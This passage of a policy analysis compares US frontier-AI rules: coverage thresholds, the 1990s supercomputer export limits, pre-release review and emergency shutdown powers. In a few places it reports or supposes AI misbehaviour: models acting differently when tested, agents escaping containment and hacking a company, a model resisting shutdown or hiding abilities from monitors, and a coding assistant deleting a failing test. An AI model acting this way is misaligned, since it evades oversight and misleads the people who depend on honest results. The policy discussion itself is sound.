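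Two bills in Congress also focus on abilities. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by capability rather than by a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, applies to "covered foundation models", for which Commerce would write regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department. The NSA would review those models for serious cyber abilities and for the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions a compute or revenue threshold, so which models the bill covers may depend largely on Commerce's rules.

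The main weakness of a capability test is that testers can't run it until the model exists. By then the developer may already be using the model internally, and thieves may have tried to steal it. The test also misses any ability that testers didn't think to check, or that their instructions and tools were too weak to bring out.

A developer that wanted to avoid coverage could submit a version with weak tools and add better ones after release. It could also train the model to refuse the kinds of questions testers ask, although users might later get around the refusals. Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Regulators would need access to a version without safeguards and would have to retest after major changes.

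Capability tests go out of date when every new model passes them, because the results no longer distinguish unusually dangerous models from ordinary ones. Officials then have to write harder tests, which takes skilled people and money. For now, Anthropic would rely on compute and company size, but it accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

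### Designation by an official

Congress can also let a named official decide which models are covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to designate covered models and entities. This approach can cover models that pose dangers the drafters did not foresee. It does not go out of date as a numerical threshold does, though a list of designated models would need regular revision.

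But officials can designate only the models they know about, so a firm that kept quiet about its best model could escape notice for months. Companies could lobby for exemptions or ask for a rival to be added, and a secretary could use designation to punish a company that had criticised the president. The June order against Anthropic had much the same effect as a designation, without published criteria or a comparison with competing models.

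The European Union combines a compute threshold with designation. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can present evidence that the model does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using published criteria that include its abilities and its number of business users. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the EU approach with US bills, which often combine a higher compute threshold with a revenue or cost test.

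An American statute could borrow the European approach and add some limits. It might require the official to publish criteria in advance, give written reasons for each designation, and explain any decision to leave out a comparable model. Each designation could expire after six months unless the official renewed it based on new evidence.

### Public and secret thresholds

The government has some good reasons to keep its cyber test secret. Once test questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. The test may also use unpatched software flaws or reveal how the NSA breaks into foreign networks. Publishing the cutoff score would let a developer adjust a model until it scored just below the cutoff.

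Keeping the NSA's tests secret makes compliance much harder. A developer can measure its model on public hacking tests without learning whether the NSA would consider the result dangerous, so it cannot plan a release date, reserve computing power for customers or decide how much to spend on safeguards. Competitors cannot check whether the NSA treated them equally, and independent scientists cannot point out a badly designed test.

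The executive order partly addresses this problem by letting a developer ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The government is also supposed to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company that gets a clear answer can plan for that model, but it still does not know whether the next one will qualify. Under a mandatory system, it could face penalties for failing to recognize that a model met a threshold the company had never seen.

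Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. Driving test authorities publish the skills they test and the standard for passing without telling candidates the route in advance. The NSA could similarly publish the types of attack it tests, how much human help the model gets, and the result that would bring a model under the rules. For example, the rules could cover any model that took over a simulated corporate network without human help in at least one of ten attempts. The NSA would keep the simulated networks secret and replace them regularly.

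This would tell attackers little that is new, because published research already describes many hacking tests in detail. Developers would learn enough to build a reasonable imitation of the test for their own use. Some would probably aim to score just below the threshold, but if they actually made their models worse at hacking to do so, that would be roughly what the regulator wanted.

A developer should also be able to get a binding answer on whether the rules cover its model. Exporters can already ask BIS how it classifies a product, and BIS regulations set a 14-day target for replies. A similar service for models could run the secret test and give the developer a written result that it could rely on until it made a major change to the model.

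### How fast a compute threshold ages

Suppose Congress sets a compute threshold equal to the largest training run today. If the largest run grows fivefold every year, it will reach ten times the threshold in about 1.4 years (log 10 / log 5). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. The rate may have changed since then, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Reaching ten times the threshold would take 1.7 years at fourfold growth and 2.1 years at threefold growth.

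If Congress wants a compute threshold to cover only the few leading labs, a fixed number will soon bring in many other companies. If it wants to cover dangerous models, a fixed number may become too high, because better methods let developers get the same ability with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 a little over two years from now.

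The same threshold can therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for the other, so an agency would need to be able to raise or lower it.

### The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s

Export officials had a similar problem with fast computers, which weapons designers use to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. They rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance, calculated from the speed and design of its processors and measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s, the government treated a computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer and restricted its export. President Clinton raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

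In 1996 Clinton divided countries into four groups. Close allies could buy American computers without a licence, while embargoed countries could buy almost none. For about 50 countries in the third group, including China, Russia, India and Israel, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to military buyers and above 7,000 to civilian buyers.

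This left companies to judge who their customers were, and some made mistakes. American computers soon reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over its sales to one laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. An exporter had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third group, even for a civilian buyer. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check each computer after delivery. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

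Ordinary computers soon passed the limit. Apple's Power Mac G4 exceeded 2,000 MTOPS when it went on sale in 1999, and Apple ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit five times in just over two years.

| In effect from | Threshold in MTOPS | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
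| 1996 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | Licences for the third group of countries |
| February 1998 | 2,000 | Advance notice for the third group |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | Advance notice for the third group |
| August 2000 | 12,500 | Advance notice for the third group |
| February 2001 | 28,000 | Advance notice for the third group |
| March 2001 | 85,000 | Advance notice for the third group |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Advance notice for the third group |

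The waiting period made the delays worse. Clinton announced the 85,000 figure in January 2001, before the 28,000 figure had taken effect. By then Congress had cut the wait to 60 days in the defence act for fiscal 2001, so the 85,000 figure took effect only weeks after the 28,000 figure.

The limit applied to each machine, so raising it did not stop a buyer from linking many cheap computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) concluded that the system for controlling high-performance computing was ineffective.

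In 2006, Commerce replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts the high-precision calculations a computer can do each second and gives more weight to the vector processors common in specialised supercomputers. The new formula was a better measure of performance in scientific computing, but Commerce still had to keep raising the threshold, which began at 0.75 weighted teraflops and is now 70.

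The ten-day notice gave officials a chance to stop a sale without delaying every exporter for months, and it could suit AI well. The slow procedure for changing the number was a mistake, since everyone knew computers would keep getting faster. The metric also failed because buyers combined computers, and AI developers can combine models in much the same way.

### Who can change the threshold

The FRONTIER Act repeats part of that mistake. Its Under Secretary for AI Security must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but may only raise them, not lower them. If the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, the largest run would use 25 times as much after two years, when the first review is due.

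Any increase would then take at least another 180 days to come into force. During that time, smaller developers would have to keep complying with requirements that the agency had already decided they did not need. Companies need time to prepare when a new rule adds duties, but an increase removes duties.

The bill is also inconsistent. It requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, which the bill does not allow. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as narrow, and the ban on lowering the threshold protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues for the opposite rule, under which the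 agency could lower the compute threshold but not raise it.

A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would leave more control with Congress. The Secretary of Energy could propose replacing the bill's 10^26 definition, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would prevent an agency from quietly extending its own power, but it would also let Congress block an urgent change by doing nothing. The supercomputer thresholds would have fallen even further behind if each increase had needed a vote.

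Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year, with legal safeguards against overly broad discretion. A statute could build on that by letting the agency raise a threshold immediately but lower it only after 60 days' notice. To limit the agency's reach, Congress could set a minimum, such as 10^24 operations, and require its own approval for any threshold below that. The agency should also be able to replace the metric, because adjusting the threshold would not help if the metric measured the wrong thing.

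### Four developers under four definitions

The differences between the definitions are easier to see with four invented developers:

- A large lab trains a model with 10^27 operations. It earns $25 billion a year and spends $30 billion on AI. Its model hacks better than almost any person.
- A small firm uses an efficient method to train an equally good hacking model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It earns $20 million a year and spends $300 million.
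- A foreign lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights for anyone to download. It earns $400 million a year and spends $2 billion. Its model falls slightly short of the NSA's threshold.
- An adapter downloads the foreign lab's weights and uses another 10^24 operations to remove the safeguards and improve the model's hacking, which takes it past the NSA's threshold. It earns $80 million a year and spends $100 million.

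The table assumes that each company's finances have been steady for three years and that its spending is all on AI research and development.

| Developer | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's framework | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Yes, top tier | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes, once the NSA designates the model |
| Small firm | No, too little compute | Depends on Commerce's rules | No, too small | Yes, if the NSA gets to test the model |
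| Foreign lab | Probably, middle tier, if it does business with Americans | Depends on Commerce's rules | Yes, because of its spending | No, just below the threshold |
| Adapter | Unclear; lowest tier if the original training counts | Depends on Commerce's rules | No, too small | Yes, if the NSA gets to test the model |

The biggest gap in coverage is the small firm's model, which is as dangerous as the large lab's but falls outside both proposals with published numbers. The executive order's definition covers it, but the order is voluntary and the NSA may never see the model unless the firm offers it. The adapter poses a similar problem and may be harder to find because it needs so little computing.

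Congress can write a definition that covers a company in Beijing, but an American agency cannot easily audit the company's offices or fine it. Once the company's model weights are public, officials can test them like anyone else. They can also put duties on American companies that host or adapt the model, which makes the rule for adapters more important.

Congress could cover more of these cases by using different tests for different duties. Developers of any size could be required to notify the agency when a model passes a fairly low compute threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, and to let the agency run a standard set of capability tests. They would face expensive duties or restrictions only if the results showed danger. An official could also order tests of a smaller or adapted model if there were credible evidence that it was dangerous, such as a report from a security researcher. The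 small firm would then have to notify the agency, and an official could order tests of the adapter's model.

The government would have to pay for the tests, or small developers would bear a cost that the size thresholds now spare them. Commerce's testing centre could not take on that work with its present budget. Without more money from Congress, it would probably test only models from companies it already knew about.

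## Reviewing a model before release

Once the rules cover a model, officials need time to examine it before customers get it. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit their models for review. The American AI Security Act would require them to submit their models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require them to get permission before they start building.

### The voluntary review

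The executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a review with AI developers. It sets out three steps before a general release:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as hospitals or utilities, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

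A May draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The final version sets a maximum of 30, and a company could offer less. That period comes before the partners get the model, and the White House set no limit on how long the partner stage lasts, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order does not specify which agency tests a model during those 30 days or what happens if the testers find something dangerous. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves agencies' roles and resources unclear.

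Section 3(c) of Trump's order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But agencies keep the powers they have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used its export control powers against Anthropic.

Developers hoped the finished framework would answer some of these questions. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent edits on a draft that month, according to Politico reporting cited by Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. On 3 August the administration announced that the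 framework was finished but did not disclose its contents.

The next day, officials gave staff from leading AI companies an overview. Masnick (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* that sources told Axios the White House did not plan to publish the text. Masnick also quotes a report that developers can submit models up to 30 days before "public release", which differs from the order's wording. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials changed the timing or the reporters simplified it.

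The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration appears not to have released the framework since.

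### What the accord and the task force added

The White House accord of 29 September added private checks but no government review. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of control: a company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord does not name the auditors or say what they must test, and no federal agency supervises it. According to CNA, the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

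Trump's Super Intelligence Force may bring a larger change. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). It has committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a council of science advisers led by David Sacks is studying the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

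The task force's leaders have moved some way from a purely voluntary approach. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), its chairman, Clayton, said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Scott Kupor, its vice chairman, said developers must test their products before release. He also said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Neither man has publicly proposed a federal power to hold back a model.

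### The mandatory review

Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk describes how its review would work:

1. Before first releasing a covered model, a developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
2. The NSA has 30 days to test the model for dangerous abilities, and may be able to take another 30.
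3. The NSA makes recommendations, and the developer generally has to carry them out before deployment.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway.

A developer would have to repeat the process before deploying a substantially modified version. Companies update their models constantly, so Commerce's definition of "substantial" would matter. A narrow definition could let a developer add powerful hacking tools after the review, while a broad one could send routine improvements back to the NSA every few weeks.

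In practice, the NSA's recommendations would be orders. The NSA might tell a developer to block a certain kind of request, which is usually feasible. It might also tell a developer to prove that nobody can get past its safeguards, but Anthropic argued in June that no developer can prove this. Congress could prevent impossible demands by requiring the NSA to identify a specific danger in each recommendation and explain how the developer can show that it has dealt with that danger.

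The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it could also let a dangerous model through before an overworked agency finishes its tests. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the NSA ask a judge for a short extension if it has evidence of serious danger.

A deadline may also protect companies less than it appears to. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks, normally has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation. When it runs out of time on a difficult case, the companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again, because they would rather wait than have the president block the deal. An AI developer that also needed government contracts or export licences would find it hard to refuse if officials suggested that it withdraw and resubmit its own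 filing.

### Permission before development

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would involve the government much earlier. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to do so and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

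For advanced models below that level, development would stop until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A company would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model, and separate approval before deploying it. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

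The main argument for starting so early is that a model can do harm before release. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

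But the pause has no fixed end, and a president who opposed AI development could extend it by leaving posts in the new department empty. The definition of superintelligence is very broad. Today's best models already outperform most people at many mental tasks, so a developer and the department could easily disagree about whether an ordinary upgrade was illegal. Congress could write a narrower law that required authorisation only for the largest training runs and let existing work continue under temporary conditions.

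The table compares what would happen under each design if the process did not go smoothly.

| Situation | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses a review | The order has no penalty | Release would break the law | Development and release would break the law |
| Testers find a serious danger | The developer decides, though other laws may apply | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations | The department can refuse approval |
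| The government is late | The developer can go ahead | The developer can go ahead | The developer would probably have to wait |

### The dispute over making review compulsory

Vance has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). One advantage is speed, since the administration had a framework two months after the order, while a mandatory system would need a new law and then regulations. The sponsors of one bill, the Great American AI Act, called the voluntary review "an important step" but asked whether the law could keep up (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

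Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" talks between companies and the government. Developers know their models best, and they may volunteer more about a problem if disclosing it cannot automatically block a release. But Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 weakens this argument, since the company says early contact with officials did not protect it. Lawyers might now advise companies to share as little as possible.

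Opponents of a mandatory system also worry about bureaucracy. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the September accord for letting companies choose their auditors, arguing that this avoids "the common pitfalls of government-run licensing". It suggests the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, could punish a lab for breaking its promises. That would be difficult while the promises are as general as having "robust" controls. Cato also complains that the accord leaves companies unsure when the government can intervene and on what grounds.

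Gottheimer argues for a mandatory review on the grounds that officials should be "actually looking at these models before they're deployed". Casar calls advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. A voluntary scheme fails if the developer of a dangerous model declines to take part, and the Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps. The largest American labs helped shape the framework, so smaller firms and developers that publish their weights are more likely to decline. A law requiring review would let officials deal with these developers if its definition covered them and officials knew their models existed.

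Companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests, because those that depend on officials' goodwill have little practical freedom to refuse their requests. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care", and that companies that stay out could face informal pressure. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 soon supported this warning. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to Telegraph reporting carried by The Business Times in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

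A statute can set a deadline and a standard of evidence that a company can enforce in court. A company cannot enforce the executive order this way. Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that pressure is still better than a legal ban, because OpenAI could bargain over its release and the delay was short, while a statute might have given officials a simple way to refuse.

Unequal treatment is another argument for a public law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that mainly large companies know the secret framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The choice of trusted partners could also distort competition. A bank that gets a new model a month before its rivals can fix its software first, but it can also use the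 model to build better products.

Even if review were mandatory, large companies could more easily afford the staff to deal with the NSA, and secret test criteria would still favour firms that have been through it before. Publishing the existing framework could partly meet Gillibrand's demand for "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House" without any new law.

The case for mandatory review is strongest for the few models that could do the most damage. Officials showed in June that they will try to stop such a model whether or not a review law exists, so developers gain little from not having one. For less capable models, the voluntary system is probably enough and can continue while Congress debates the rest.

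### Who would do the testing

For a useful review, testers first need secure access and a version of the model without its safeguards. Besides running a set of questions, they give the model tools and let it attempt long tasks, while other specialists try to get past the safeguards on the version meant for the public. If they find a problem, the developer needs time to fix it and the testers need time to check the fix. Thirty days is a short time for all this, especially for biology, where experts may have to judge the answers by hand.

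The number of models adds to the pressure. Suppose five companies each submit a model or a major update every two months. The average number under review equals the rate of submissions multiplied by the length of a review:

- With 30-day reviews, 5/60 × 30 = 2.5 models at a time.
- With 60-day reviews, 5/60 × 60 = 5 models at a time.

Using the extension routinely would therefore double the number of models that testers had to handle at once. Their workload would grow further if two labs released models in the same week. The NSA has many skilled hackers, but they have other work, and the agency would need help from the Energy Department's laboratories to test for biological weapons risks. Commerce's small testing centre could not provide much help. Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million for CISA to fill critical posts, MeriTalk reported, but that agency mainly defends networks.

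Testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The government can limit this risk by testing on the developer's servers, or in a secure room at the developer's site, without taking a copy of the weights. That may not be enough for foreign developers. Ropes & Gray notes that submitting a model to an American spy agency could raise security concerns in their home countries.

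Outside evaluators could do some of the work. The draft Great American AI Act would have Commerce's testing centre certify "independent verification organizations", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each large developer would have to hire one to check that its safety procedures were adequate and that it followed them. This is closer to a financial audit than a hacking test, since an auditor could approve a company's procedures without learning whether its newest model can hack into a power station.

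Gottheimer accepts that outside testers can help developers but argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about tests that use classified methods. Private specialists may be as good as officials, or better, at much of the other work, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. In June, many of them quickly saw that the Amazon findings were less alarming than the White House believed.

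Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem. Under the September accord, a company picks and pays its own auditor, and it may not rehire one that delays a profitable release. Kupor has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials can still verify the results. A stronger arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund and let the testing centre assign an evaluator to each model. The evaluator would report to the government and the developer at the same time.

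American officials could also accept some results from foreign government and independent testers instead of repeating every test, though they would still want to run their own classified ones. Britain's AI Security Institute has been evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and already gets early access to models through voluntary agreements. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also agreed to some independent testing under the Paris call, an international declaration. Google, Meta and the US government had not signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared.

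### What a 60-day review does to the release calendar

Epoch AI's capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and a model has typically held first place on it for roughly seven weeks. A full 60-day review would last longer than that, so a model might be out of date before anyone could buy it, depending on how the government treats the next model.

Suppose company A has a model ready on 1 March 2027, and company B has a better one ready 49 days later, on 19 April. In the table, each company submits its model the day it is ready and releases it as soon as the review ends.

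| Review of A | Review of B | A's release | B's release | A's time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 March | 19 April | 49 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 30 April | 18 June | 49 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 30 April | 19 May | 19 days |
| 60 days | None | 30 April | 19 April | None |

If company A and its competitor both wait 60 days, customers get each model two months later, but A keeps its full lead. If only A's review is extended by 30 days, A loses 30 days of that lead. Unequal reviews could therefore hurt a company more than long ones, and an official could greatly help a competitor by approving its model early. This is a good reason to require officials to explain every extension in writing.

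The last row could describe competition with a Chinese developer or with an American firm that the rules do not cover. A never leads, and the review also improves security less because the public already has a more capable model. Officials might still find a weakness in A's safeguards, but they would have a poor case for keeping A off the market just because it has an ability that anyone could get from B.

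The calendar does not show that a 60-day review is too long. The index measures general ability, and the model that ranks first may not be the most dangerous one for hacking. A company can also keep earning money from a model that has lost first place, since customers do not all switch at once. Developers can shorten the delay by submitting an almost finished model while their own safety tests are still running.

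The 60-day delay keeps a new hacking ability from attackers, but also from defenders, such as a hospital that could have used the model to find flaws in its own network. To help defenders, Congress could add the executive order's early access for trusted partners to a mandatory review. Once the NSA had finished its most urgent tests, perhaps after two weeks, selected defenders could start using the model while the rest of the review continued.

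### Signs that a review is failing

Congress could require the reviewing agency to publish a few figures every six months, without revealing anything about its tests. These would be the main warning signs:

- The agency misses deadlines. Under the American AI Security Act, a missed deadline could put a model on the market that nobody had finished checking.
- Nearly every review needs an extension. Congress would then have a 60-day review in practice and should either fund more testers or admit that 30 days is unrealistic.
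- Companies often withdraw models and submit them again near the deadline, which may mean that officials are restarting the clock by pressure.
- The agency grants many waivers, or grants them mainly to companies on good terms with the president. It should publish the reason for each one.
- Comparable models wait for very different lengths of time.
- Important developers stay out of a voluntary scheme, or send in versions much weaker than the ones they later release.
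- Outside researchers keep finding serious dangers soon after release that the reviewers missed.
- The tests never change an outcome. If 40 models go through and none is delayed, altered or given stronger safeguards, the review may be a formality.

The last sign is easy to misread, because a review that never blocks anything may still be working well if developers fix problems before they submit a model, knowing that testers will look for them. The agency could find out by asking developers to record the changes they made to prepare for a review. It could also occasionally give its testers a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it. Airport security officials test their screeners similarly, by sending undercover staff through with fake weapons.

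## Stopping a model in an emergency

A review before release can miss a danger, and it is no help once customers are using the model. Several proposals would therefore let the government stop a model before any dispute over the decision is resolved. Two reached the House on 23 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Commerce Secretary. The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce to ask a judge. A group of senators was working on another version in September.

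### The proposals compared

An emergency law must specify what harm triggers the power, how sure the government must be, who decides, what an order can require, how long it lasts and what ends it. The table describes the two House bills from their texts. The other two proposals are not public, so the table relies on Baker Botts's summary of Anthropic's draft and, for the Senate version, on *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed what aides and others told Reuters.

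| Part | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes | Same figures, shorter list of causes | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control | Catastrophic risk; details unsettled |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Foreseeable, near-term risk; standard of proof not public | Determination that the incident occurred | Not public |
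| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The government; agency not public |
| What an order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part | Release or use | Running the model, all user access or particular accounts | Release |
| Length | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Not public | No limit | Not public |
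| What ends it | Expiry, meeting the order's own criteria, or the risk passing | Not public | Reconsideration or a court ruling | A court ruling, if the company sues |

John Thune, the majority leader, negotiated the Senate draft with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain advanced models. The negotiators had not settled how far that power should go. Klobuchar also wanted developers to test their models with government experts.

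Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl reporting relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He loses the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. The negotiators appear not to have published a text.

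### How bad and how soon

The FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that "is not publicly available"
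- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

For an emergency order, the risk must also be imminent, which the bill defines only as "present or impending". Under that definition, it is unclear whether a risk that might materialise in three months is impending.

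The bill is also unclear about what counts as publicly available. It excludes information already available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If a textbook explains an attack, a model that repeats it does not count as creating a catastrophic risk. But if only a rival's chatbot explains the attack, the exclusion does not apply, and the company would have to argue that the rival's help is publicly available. A dispute like the one over Fable 5 could depend on that argument, because Anthropic's main evidence was that other models could do the same things.

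Anthropic's draft covers only emergencies caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. By Baker Botts' account, this leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. The draft also seems to omit "dangerous automated research," which Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) lists among the dangers in Anthropic's June policy framework.

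Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI labs have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That does not make the threshold too high, because the government is meant to act before such harm occurs. But it would exclude some serious emergencies. Suppose a model is about to help criminals shut down a group of hospitals, and officials expect 20 deaths and $300 million in damage. Neither proposal would let the government use its emergency power. Congress could allow milder orders for harms of that size, such as blocking one kind of request for two weeks, and keep full shutdowns for the worst cases.

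The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) instead requires an incident to have already occurred. This makes the government's case easier to prove, because investigators can examine logs rather than predict an attack. The damage threshold is also lower, at ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from something the model did that its developer or operator did not intend. Some incidents count even without damage, including a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or escaping control.

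But Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident, even if it had strong evidence that an attack was coming. The bill also defines one kind of incident very broadly. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, which programmers see regularly. The bill does require the department's response to be proportionate, so a court would probably overturn an order to shut down a model over a deleted test.

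### An official or a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official can act within hours, and an order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait.

This first, provisional order requires little evidence. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding", so a Secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods. Congress could fix this by requiring Commerce to publish its methods within a year of the law passing.

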